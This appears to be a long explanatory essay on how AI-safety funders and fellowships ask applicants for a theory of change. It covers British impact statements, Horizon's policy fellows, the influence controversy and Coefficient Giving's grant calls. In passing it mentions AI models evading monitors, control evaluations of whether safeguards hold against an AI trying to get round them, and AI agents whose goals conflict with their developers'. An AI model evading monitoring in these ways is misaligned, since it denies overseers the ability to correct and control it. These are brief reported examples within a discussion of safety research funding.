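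Her last objection was that application forms push projects to grow too large. While applying to Lightspeed for funding to review research on stimulants, she added a plan to develop a method for people to test medication on themselves. She didn't want to do this work and removed the plan before submitting. She blamed questions about expansion more than the impact question. Something similar had happened in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund asked about "maximum scale" and some people requested enormous sums.

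One commenter replied that funders could do more to help people with small projects think bigger, as investors do with new companies. Testing vegans for nutritional deficiencies, for instance, might become a medical service for the most important researchers on existential risk. This could be good advice for some people, but it assumes that people who are good at a small project would also be good at a larger one. Elizabeth thought her slowness to imagine large effects was connected to the traits that made her good at careful research.

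### Evidence from British research councils

The only evidence on most of this dispute is personal testimony, but Britain's research councils, a much larger funder, introduced a similar requirement called "Pathways to Impact" in 2009. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants had to attach two pages on how they would work with people outside universities and bring about change there, and write up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit from the research and how.

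*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) analysed interviews with 50 academics in Britain and Australia about writing statements like these. The interviews were part of Jennifer Chubb's doctoral research (University of York, 2016). According to Times Higher Education, the academics were senior, spoke anonymously and came from two research-intensive universities, one in each country. All had written such statements, and some had also reviewed them.

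Chubb and Watermeyer concluded that fierce competition for money was leading to "impact sensationalism". In *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, published in The Conversation, they reported that several interviewees felt they were creating "falsehoods" and "untruths", particularly when the research had no obvious use. Others called the predictions of impact "charades", "illusions" or "made up stories".

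The interviews are fairly good evidence that experienced, successful researchers sometimes exaggerate when a funder asks about impact. But 50 people at two universities don't represent all applicants, so we can't tell how often this happens. We also can't tell whether exaggeration won anyone a grant, or whether the same people would have exaggerated as much elsewhere in the application if nobody had asked about impact. The interviews support Elizabeth's fear of dishonesty more than her fear of false beliefs, since these academics knew they were making things up, and someone who had come to believe an inflated claim wouldn't have confessed to exaggerating it.

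In related interviews with 51 professors and other senior academics, described by Social Science Space (2017), some welcomed the emphasis on impact as a chance to make their work more visible and accessible.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the councils, dropped both documents from 1 March 2020. It wanted to reduce bureaucracy, according to an internal memo described in Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*. UKRI also said the statements had been of little use in deciding whom to fund, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. The government described the old rule as a demand to "precisely forecast" long-term benefits. A columnist in Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier* disputed this description and doubted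 that dropping the statements was a good idea.

UKRI stopped requiring a separate impact statement, but it still judged proposals partly on their impact. The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers to discuss impact in the main case for their project and warned them they would get no extra pages for it. In January 2022 UKRI opened a consultation on the role of impact in proposals, according to Research Professional News' *Consultation follows controversial move to scrap Pathways to Impact requirement*.

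The British case shows that a funder can collect thousands of impact statements and find that they hardly help it choose. It is only a rough guide to AI safety, though, because the councils asked about any social or economic benefit, in fields where many researchers had not chosen their subject for its usefulness. The Long-Term Future Fund had a narrower aim, which many of its applicants already shared.

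### Ways to repair the question

Elizabeth suggested several changes, including asking applicants to describe their 5th, 50th, 99th and 99.9th percentile outcomes. She added that idea to her essay after two readers commented. Nick Laing complained that funders of social enterprises want applicants to describe the best 1 per cent of possible results as though they were almost certain. Raemon asked whether any application form included questions about both a median outcome and a very good one. Elizabeth had given both in a 2022 application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

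A project has a 5 per cent chance of doing no better than its 5th percentile outcome, and a 1 per cent chance of beating its 99th. Take Elizabeth's plan to offer nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism. Under the existing question, an applicant might write: "By correcting nutritional deficiencies, this project will make researchers more productive and improve humanity's chances of survival." Here is an invented answer in percentile form, for a project that aims to test 20 people:

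| Percentile | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5th | Only five people take the tests, and the results are too few to be useful. |
| 50th | Twenty people take the tests, four find a deficiency, and two feel better after treating it. |
| 99th | The tests reveal a common deficiency. After reading about it, 200 more people get tested, and several researchers on catastrophic risks can work much longer hours. |

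The applicant can now be honest about the likely result and still mention the long shot. The funder can also check the medians across many grants. If 40 grantees each give a median, about 20 should match or beat their own. If only eight do, the applicants as a group were too optimistic.

The 99th percentile is much harder to check. Even if all 40 estimates are accurate, there is a 67 per cent chance (0.99⁴⁰) that no project exceeds its 99th-percentile estimate. Dishonest applicants could therefore exaggerate that estimate, which is the one a funder practising hits-based giving would care about most. Laing also thought that many people outside effective altruism would struggle with the format.

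A percentile answer also might have been right about how much the real project would achieve but wrong about how it would achieve it. Elizabeth said that many prominent people in effective altruism got tested, but mostly on their own initiative after she wrote about iron deficiency. She hadn't known beforehand that iron would be the main problem.

She also proposed a list of intermediate goals that the funder already accepts, such as making researchers on existential risk more productive. Applicants would explain how they would reach a goal but not why it mattered. She later saw the Long-Term Future Fund support a project whose applicant had done this unprompted. She took this as mild evidence that the approach works and that forms may not need to mention it. But the applicant was fairly well connected and probably had good references, so the grant doesn't show that a stranger could do the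 same.

Elizabeth also wanted applicants to be able to let someone else argue for their project's impact. Her friend could have described the events and named a respected person who thought they helped reduce existential risk. Applicants wouldn't have to claim motives they don't have, but those who already know respected people would get an even bigger advantage.

Comparing projects might be easier than predicting their impact. Elizabeth couldn't say how much a project would improve humanity's chances, but often felt able to say that it was twice as useful as something the funder had already supported. The August post on marginal grants gave applicants some examples to compare their projects with, although the fund wrote it for donors and asked applicants not to tailor their projects to it.

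Her simplest suggestions were to drop the words "on the world" and to ask applicants separately why they want to do a project and how it would reduce a risk. Herd proposed telling applicants that it was fine not to have a grand narrative, because the funder might see one that they had missed. He thought somebody still had to work out how the project would help, but that funder and applicant could share the job. Herd's proposal seems the most useful change for the effort involved, since it takes one sentence and may reassure people who would otherwise not apply.

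### What the forms asked afterwards

EA Funds seems to have kept the question. Manifund's *private test 2024 may 15 1542* (2024), a joke application posted in May 2024 on a test version of its website, reproduces what appear to be the EA Funds prompts. The question about impact on the world has the same wording as in 2023. It comes after a request for the "specific actions or steps" the project might involve and before a question about how these relate to the fund's goals. By January 2026, EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* said applying would take less than an hour and listed "What is a Theory of Change?" among its frequently asked questions.

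The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for less in its *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, a form it used in 2024 or later and has since replaced. It still requested a plan for improving humanity's long-term prospects, but only in one to three sentences and only through actions over "the next few years", and said a very short explanation was fine. Applicants also had to say how confident they were in their spending plan, with percentages where possible. This is close to the percentile proposal, but the percentages concerned how applicants would use the money, not what it would achieve.

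## 2021–2025: Policy fellowships grow and 80,000 Hours ranks policy first

In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of what it might support, and a master's degree leading towards policy work came at the bottom. By then, people who wanted to work on AI in the US government could also enter through a fellowship that paid a full salary in Washington. Open Philanthropy launched it in 2021, and the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service now runs a much larger version.

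### Open Philanthropy's fellowship

Such fellowships are fairly common in Washington. An outside organisation pays an expert's salary for a year or two while the expert works in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank. Open Philanthropy expected its programme to feel much like existing ones, such as TechCongress, but it chose people differently. Its 2021 announcement listed three main criteria: "sufficient alignment" with Open Philanthropy's own interest in the long-term future, fit for policy work, and some expertise relevant to new technology. Open Philanthropy planned to give personality and communication skills more weight than knowledge of government, because a training course can teach someone how congressional committees work.

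The organisers, posting on the EA Forum as Technology Policy Fellowship, published the application questions. Applicants had to say what they wanted from the fellowship and why they would be good at it. They also had to write up to 500 words on one specific policy that the US government should pursue and why it would be beneficial, and explain how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals for technology's effects on society. They did not have to explain how they might get such a policy adopted.

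In a public question session that August, Open Philanthropy said much of the fellowship's value came from starting people on careers that included some time in the US government. It therefore focused on citizens and people who might become citizens, since many of the most influential jobs are closed to others. It also expected some fellows to find that government didn't suit them and go to technology companies or effective altruist organisations. Their understanding of policymaking would still be useful there, so few outcomes would count as failures.

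All 15 finalists in the first round found a host. According to Open Philanthropy's published profiles, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Only three of the ten AI fellows started in government: Lisa Einstein at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office, and Julia Pan on a Senate subcommittee.

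Open Philanthropy's grant page lists a cost of $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow including the expense of running the programme. The amount per fellow was more than five times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant at the time. For the second round, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* offered recent graduates $70,000 and more experienced people $105,000, plus $15,000 a year for health care.

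### Horizon expands the programme

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, had the idea for the fellowship while recruiting staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot said in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that CSET had often found it safer to hire policy people and teach them about AI than to hire technical people who had never worked in policy. Few programmes gave technical people policy experience. Zwetsloot had no charity to run one through, so Open Philanthropy hosted the first round. Horizon then became a separate organisation and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year.

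Horizon's application form for the 2026 cohort, as described by Opportunity Desk, required a CV and short answers about motivations and experience, each up to 200 words. Reviewers graded the written material without knowing who had submitted it, and successful applicants went on to a paid work test and interviews. Blind grading should reduce the advantage of knowing the funder, which had worried critics of the Long-Term Future Fund, but applicants who know what reviewers like to read would still have an edge.

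The call for the 2027 cohort, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), puts attitude, ability and knowledge above formal credentials. Applicants generally need expertise in a technology but no policy experience. Junior fellows get a base salary of $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Fellows get $130,000, and senior fellows, a new grade for people with about 12 years' experience or more, get at least $190,000. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon didn't want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

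*2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on effective altruism's opportunities board, has a "routes to impact" heading, where the board's editors list building skills and career capital (the experience, contacts and credentials that help someone get later jobs) and testing one's fit for a career. These routes end with a better-prepared person, and the editors don't explain there how that person would reduce a risk.

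In April 2025, Horizon added a part-time Career Accelerator, which offers mentoring, training and grants of up to $100,000. Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* (2026) says Horizon had planned for about 150 applications and 15 places. It received almost 350 applications and admitted 28 people, about 8 per cent of applicants. The second cohort had about 45 people.

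Participants who want money submit a proposal of up to about 1,000 words. According to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), Horizon bases its decision on "the policy career benefit" it expects. Coefficient Giving's career grants also require a case for what the career would achieve, so someone applying to both with the same plan might write about risk for Coefficient Giving and about job prospects for Horizon. Horizon can judge its criterion more easily, because it can find out within a year or two whether someone got a policy job.

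By January 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest cohort, according to its *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon said staff time was the main limit on further growth.

### The charge that donors were staffing Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico in October, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

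Some critics worried that the fellows might lead Congress to neglect other AI risks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, thought Congress might legislate on AI only once before losing interest. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic and other risks at the same time. Analysts can do that, but Congress might still legislate only once, so the reply doesn't fully answer Venkatasubramanian.

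Others objected to the financial ties. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in the AI company Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy programme officer responsible for the fellowship in 2021, was on Anthropic's board by 2023. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

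Zwetsloot replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, or direct them to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in its own programme. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from the investment into philanthropy. Federal law allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies, and Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organisations do the same.

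The denial about selecting for beliefs doesn't fit the first round very well. The 2021 announcement listed "alignment" with Open Philanthropy's priorities as a criterion, and the form included a question about it, though an applicant could have matched those priorities without sharing the funder's view of the danger. Bordelon also found an August 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks. The same document said the fellowship valued "ideological diversity", and there is some evidence of this in the first class. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness and went to a project on equity in civic technology, and Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI.

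Horizon was also less open about its funding than about its fellows. Four days after the Politico report, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That overstates the secrecy around the first class, since Open Philanthropy published the fellows' names, hosts and total cost. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since then, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money came from it.

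Tax filings only partly show who funds Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, more than from any other source. The next three sources gave $7.5 million, $6.5 million and $3.4 million, but they distribute money on behalf of other donors, so the filings don't show whose money it was. Horizon told the Chronicle that it refuses donations intended to influence specific policies.

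Whether licensing would help companies such as Anthropic depends on which models would need a licence. Raji thought only a few companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would entrench them. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies but not start-ups. Both could be right, because a start-up building small systems would be exempt, while one trying to catch up with the leaders would have to meet the requirements just as it became a serious competitor.

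The clearest example of lobbying in Bordelon's article involves RAND researcher Jeff Alstott, who wrote a licensing proposal and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. Horizon's fellows were close to important decisions, and two attended a closed Senate forum on AI, but the evidence doesn't show that they changed any decisions. Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy.

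Later criticism has the same gap. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, written in or after August 2025, notes that Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill giving American customers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon's own profiles, which credit one fellow with "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, are better evidence of involvement. The article also counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

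Horizon replied that host organisations decide what fellows do. This reasonably answers the charge that donors control fellows, but it also limits what a donor can expect. If a senator directs a fellow's work, the donor has to hope that a well-informed office will make better decisions about AI, whatever its politics. 80,000 Hours made a similar argument for government careers in 2019.

### Why 80,000 Hours changed its ranking

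In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy from second to first in its career ranking, swapping it with technical safety research. Its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons for the change. Some describe changes in the world, some describe changes in expert opinion, and some would have been just as true several years earlier.

| Reason given | Kind | Comment |
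|---|---|---|
| Experts were increasingly excited about "technical AI governance" | Expert opinion | This means using technical skill to design policies, such as rules on computing power and tests for dangerous abilities. |
| Many technically skilled people were choosing governance | Expert opinion | Their choices show what they believe, but also leave fewer gaps for others to fill. |
| Governance staff inside AI companies clearly mattered | Mostly opinion | Jack Clark and Miles Brundage already had such jobs at OpenAI in 2019. |
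| There were many more jobs, and governments were readier to act | Change in the world | This gave advisers more openings to recommend. |
| Governance was less developed than technical research | Held earlier | It was at least as true in 2017. |
| Companies were resisting rules meant to reduce risk | Change in the world | Supporters of such rules might need more advocates. |
| Governance also addresses misuse, totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds | Held earlier | 80,000 Hours was highly uncertain how much of the total risk these made up. |
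| Faster progress and fiercer competition might require decisions that buy time for safety research | Mixed | The worry about a race was old, but the faster progress was new. |
| Technical solutions need rules to make companies use them | Held earlier | 80,000 Hours now found this more plausible, and such rules more feasible. |

The older arguments may explain why policy was already near the top of the ranking, but they can't explain why the ranking changed in 2024. The best explanations for the timing are the increase in jobs and governments' greater readiness to act. In 2017, Brundage had said the field had nothing very "actionable" to propose. By 2024, 80,000 Hours could list proposals for concerned officials to work on, covering standards and testing, information security, legal liability and computing power. It could also point to international summits, the European Union's AI Act, US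 export controls on chips and an executive order from President Biden.

These reasons could also weaken. Governments can lose interest, and taking a job adds little if several equally good people are competing for it. The Accelerator's 350 applications for 28 places suggest that many people wanted to enter the field by 2025, though Horizon said that employers wanted more candidates than it could supply.

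80,000 Hours listed its reasons for the ranking without saying how much weight it gave each, so readers can't tell whether the ranking would change if one of them was wrong. It stressed that technical research was still extremely valuable, that many people would do better in technical research than in policy, and that some work belongs to both fields. A reader with a strong talent for one field would therefore have little reason to switch because of the new ranking.

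The announcement ended with a link to *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Open Philanthropy's post about the policy people it wanted in the field. A footnote disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Open Philanthropy also funded the main fellowship, so its agreement with 80,000 Hours was not an independent check on the advice. The funding doesn't show that Open Philanthropy influenced the ranking, and it also paid for a great deal of technical research.

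### The 2025 decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it still produced advice on many others. In 2025, it announced that it would put its new effort into helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, before governments had settled on laws and norms, and that too few people were working on the risks.

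80,000 Hours kept its older articles online but planned few new ones on subjects unrelated to AI. It set a higher bar for listing jobs that didn't involve reducing risks from AI and for advising applicants mainly interested in other problems, though advisers would still speak to some of them. Advising changed less than the podcast and articles because advisers already prioritized people interested in AI. Staff were to judge work by how much it would help AI go better, so advice on biosecurity could qualify if AI made biological attacks easier.

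One commenter, Rocky, found the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch it under another name. She argued that smaller projects could not quickly replace 13 years of experience, search rankings and trust, and that a world close to AGI would still need people working on nuclear weapons and pandemics. 80,000 Hours replied that it accepted these risks were real and that a second website was still possible, but it had to decide how to use its existing staff and website, which did not reflect how urgent it thought AI was.

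This is a better answer to what 80,000 Hours should say about its own views than to Rocky's worry. A student who has never thought about AI may come for general career advice, and 80,000 Hours conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its impact on AI. It also suggested that readers consider updating their own "theory of change" in case AI transformed society soon, though nobody had to submit the result.

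### Where to work in US AI policy

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours published *The US AI policy landscape*, which advises readers to choose the AI problem that worries them most, find a policy that might reduce it, then look for an institution with the power to act. Someone worried about an AI takeover might want companies to be required to run safety tests before releasing powerful systems. They could then consider working at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates advanced models, or in Congress, which could pass such a requirement. The article covers much of what Brundage's 2017 guide had left open.

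The guide covers five kinds of institution: the White House, federal departments and agencies, Congress, major states such as California, and think tanks and advocacy groups. The White House can act within hours in a crisis, but it has only about 2,000 staff, most of whom join after years of work elsewhere. Agencies have far more people and money but often change slowly. Think tanks have no formal power and rely on persuading people who have it. The guide also shows that policy can change quickly with the president. Biden expanded restrictions on chip exports, and Trump rolled back the broad controls in 2025.

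80,000 Hours also advises beginners not to specialise in AI too early. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones, but will make contacts and learn how policy works. The organisation recommends building expertise before a "policy window" opens, a short period when a crisis or discovery makes new laws possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which left newcomers little time to learn the subject. For practical help, 80,000 Hours refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website that Horizon runs.

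In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still uses its 2024 ranking, with AI governance and policy first and technical safety research second. The advice to build general experience is harder to follow for someone who also accepts that AGI may arrive by 2030. A person who applied to Horizon by the August 2026 deadline would probably start work in summer 2027 and, with a renewal, finish in summer 2029. In 2019, 80,000 Hours recommended careers in which people might rise over decades. But the 2025 guide suggests that people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should work on AI sooner and consider jobs as congressional staff, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to faster promotion.

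## 2024–2026: Calls for proposals make the theory of change a criterion

In Open Philanthropy's early years, its staff wrote the case for each grant themselves. By 2025 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was also issuing requests for proposals, where it named the work it wanted and the criteria it would use. Its request on AI governance listed "theory of change" first among six criteria, so applicants knew that reviewers would judge their path to impact.

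### The six criteria

Under the first criterion, Coefficient Giving asked whether a project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justified the activities it would fund. A proposal can have a plausible strategy but ask for money for activities that don't advance it. For example, a group might argue convincingly that governments need independent tests of AI models, then request funding for a conference that doesn't include any work on designing them.

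The second criterion was the applicant's track record. The third was strategic judgment, which included deciding well under uncertainty, explaining one's reasoning openly and attending to the size of effects. Reviewers also considered whether applicants had identified the risks that mattered instead of listing every possible one, whether the budget was reasonable, and whether the project was the right size. They judged all this "holistically", without points or fixed weights.

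Applicants first sent an expression of interest, a short application that Coefficient Giving used to decide who could submit a full proposal. It suggested spending no more than an hour on this, and reviewers looked mainly at the first three criteria. Most applicants rejected at this stage got no feedback. A full proposal took another two to six hours. Applicants who passed that stage worked with a grant investigator and could still change their plans.

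Two of the three first-stage criteria concern the applicant more than the project. A thoughtful path to impact is also evidence of strategic judgment, so a good answer could help an application in two ways. A strong record might sometimes make up for a weak answer. For training programmes, Coefficient Giving expected successful projects to have a solid record or a compelling case that they would reduce catastrophic risk, but not necessarily both.

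### Who had to look elsewhere

First grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. People with smaller projects could apply if other funders had turned them down. In August 2025, Coefficient Giving suggested five alternatives, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had averaged about $35,000.

A shortage of staff time probably explains the preference for large grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Directing $30 million over 2,000 working hours works out to $15,000 an hour. At that rate, a grantmaker has about 27 hours for a $400,000 grant and less than three hours for a $40,000 grant, including time for meetings and proposals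 that fail.

Coefficient Giving also preferred research done at or in close collaboration with an established institution, such as a think tank or academic lab. Independent researchers could still apply, and a carefully limited project with expert advisers could make up for a short track record. The funder generally discouraged new organisations with several broad aims, and referred individuals who wanted to study or change careers to its separate programme. It excluded governance work without major relevance to catastrophic risk.

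It expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but said that familiarity with its general outlook would probably improve their chances. A newcomer with an unusual idea and no institutional affiliation could therefore be at a disadvantage before anyone had examined the argument.

### A model answer, link by link

Suppose a think tank asks for $300,000 a year for two years to design a system for reporting AI incidents. It might answer the first criterion like this:

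> AI companies sometimes discover dangerous behaviour in their models, such as evading a monitor, and other companies may not hear about it until they find the same behaviour in their own. We will draft a rule requiring companies to report such incidents confidentially to a regulator. In the first year, we will interview safety staff and aviation investigators, write the legal text, and test a reporting form with three companies. In the second, we will advise two legislative offices that have asked for a draft. If the rule passes, companies can fix a fault before it causes a catastrophe. Passing the rule is the step most likely to fail. If neither office has introduced a bill after 18 months, we will offer the form to companies as a voluntary standard.

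A reviewer could test each link separately.

| Link | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't hear about faults that others have found | Ask safety staff at two companies for examples | They already share this information informally |
| The think tank can write a usable rule | Ask a legislative lawyer to read its earlier drafts | It has written only general reports |
| A legislature passes the rule | Call the two offices and ask who opposes it | The offices agreed only to read the draft |
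| Companies report honestly | Compare the rule with reporting systems in aviation | A company risks a fine for reporting but not for staying silent |
| Another company acts in time to prevent a catastrophe | Take a known incident and ask what a second company would have changed | Nobody can name a decision that would have been different |

The reviewer should spend the most time on the least likely step. Suppose the five chances, from top to bottom, are 0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.0072. If the reviewer learns from a phone call that a powerful legislator will sponsor the bill, the third chance might rise from 0.1 to 0.3, which would triple the result. Proving that the think tank can write the rule would raise the second chance from 0.9 to 1, which would increase the result by only 11 per cent.

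The reviewer should also ask whether another group is already drafting the same rule, because if so, the grant might change very little. To apply the second half of the criterion, they can ask which link each budget item strengthens. The interviews and legal drafting clearly strengthen one, but a $60,000 launch event probably wouldn't.

A reviewer can't do all this from a form that takes an hour to write. At the first stage, they can mostly check that the theory of change has no missing links and that the applicant knows which link is weakest. Phone calls have to wait until the full investigation.

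### The technical call

Open Philanthropy itself set out much more of the path to impact in its 2025 call for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest.

The funder published two scenarios that worried it. In one, AI agents with roughly human abilities develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. In the other, AI systems become so much more capable than people that earlier safety methods stop working. It then listed 21 research areas that might help. One was "control evaluations", which test whether a set of safeguards would hold if the AI tried to get round them. As with the FTX Future Fund's list of projects, an applicant who chose that area could concentrate on their plan and their ability to carry it out.

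Coefficient Giving told applicants that it "may" ask them to connect their proposals to the two scenarios, but it did not say that every applicant would have to provide a path to impact.

This saves applicants work, but if the funder has misjudged what matters, everyone who follows its list repeats the mistake. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew, which were not necessarily the most important. It marked eight areas as favourites and three as having a high bar. Two of those three were conceptual work on the risks themselves and entirely new approaches to controlling superintelligence. Applicants in these two areas would have had to argue most of the path to impact themselves, and a hits-based funder would look for long shots in the same areas.

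The funder may have found it easier to describe a shared path to impact for technical projects than for policy ones. The same experiment can be useful to several AI companies, while a policy proposal may depend on one legislature, one agency's powers and the timing of an election.

### Coefficient Giving looks for its own projects

Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep the governance call open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. It was pleased with the projects it had funded and expected its spending on AI governance to grow, but it wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps they thought critical. It said it would probably open more governance calls but had not decided when.

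Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, had explained the previous month that funders weren't receiving promising applications for most of the work they wanted done (*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, 2025, posted as lukeprog). The gaps included policy work in neglected countries, technology to verify international AI treaties, and better systems for reporting incidents.

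Muehlhauser wanted to dramatically expand "active grantmaking", in which Coefficient Giving staff outline a project that would fill a gap, look for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The founder can reshape the project, but staff have worked out at least part of the path to impact before anyone applies. Muehlhauser thought the method had worked very well but took much more staff time than assessing applications.

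Staff time for evaluating proposals was already short. A grantmaker who left the governance team in early 2026 said they regularly saw potentially worthwhile proposals rejected or delayed because nobody could evaluate them properly. Moving staff to active grantmaking makes this worse for people who apply with their own ideas, unless the funder hires enough new staff to do both.

The technical team was also starting projects. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists planning new organisations among the tasks for trainee grantmakers. It says the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025.

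In 2026, Coefficient Giving launched a public call for founders. Its *About Project Tailwind* says it is also using talent scouts and paying people who refer successful founders. The funder offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says founders will "need to articulate a compelling theory of change". They can choose from the funder's list of initiatives or propose something else.

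Coefficient Giving can also approve grants very quickly after a conversation. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved the grant 12 days after first speaking to Tsimerman about it.

### Who states the path now?

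Muehlhauser's list named gaps but did not explain how filling each one would reduce a risk. Someone hoping to build a project on monitoring AI behaviour and tracking incidents asked Coefficient Giving for its motivations, "the theories of change", and the research behind its choice of gaps, although funders normally ask applicants for this information.

Asking for a theory of change was reasonable, because the answer could change the project. An incident database meant to persuade legislators needs a few serious, well-documented cases that anyone can read, while one meant to help engineers fix faults needs technical details that companies might share only in confidence. A founder who knows only that the funder wants "incident tracking" could build the wrong kind.

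Active grantmaking also makes independent review harder. The people who thought of the project may also recruit its founder and recommend the grant. A founder with doubts may keep quiet when a funder is offering to pay for the whole organisation. Senior staff can question the idea, but outsiders can do so only if the funder publishes its reasoning.

Grant applicants usually have to diagnose what the field needs, design a project that would help and show that they can run it. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, thought few people could do all three, and proposed that funders hire strategists, publish detailed plans and invite people to apply to carry them out. Reviewers would then only have to judge whether an applicant could run a given project. Kim gave the example of the Institute for Progress, which pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea,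 and then helps to find a leader.

One commenter objected that people often do better work on their own ideas, but noted that one charity incubator seems to succeed by matching founders with ideas from others. Dividing the work also doesn't help if the strategist is wrong. Kim had the impression from conversations with grantmakers that the major funders had no explicit written strategy to judge proposals against. If so, applicants have to argue for their path to impact without knowing what overall plan, if any, it should fit into.

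### Research or advocacy

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from May and June 2025, Jason Green-Lowe complained instead that funders paid for too much research that was several steps away from changing a law, and too little advocacy. Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the question as executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws and had failed to get money from most of the major funders.

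Green-Lowe ranked work by its distance from a decision that would change AI companies' incentives:

| Steps removed | Work |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials pass or enforce a rule |
| 1 | Advocates try to persuade officials |
| 2 | Specialists draft laws for the advocates to promote |
| 3 | Researchers suggest or assess policies |
| 4 | Researchers study general questions, such as what kinds of risk exist |

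Work at each step is useful only if somebody uses it at the next. A surveyor can save 1,000 builders a lot of time, but if only two people are building a house, one of them shouldn't spend the year surveying. Green-Lowe thought AI governance had too many people working on the early steps relative to the later ones.

Green-Lowe used job titles on websites and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates working on US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. This excluded CAIP's own staff of ten, whom Green-Lowe expected to lose their jobs. If all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio to 3.1. Green-Lowe did a similar count of staff at five large funders and found the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political experience. Green-Lowe suspected that grantmakers favoured research because it was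 familiar.

The ratio doesn't show by itself that the balance is wrong. Suppose progress depends on the number of advocates, A, and researchers, R, according to

progress = Aᵃ × Rᵇ

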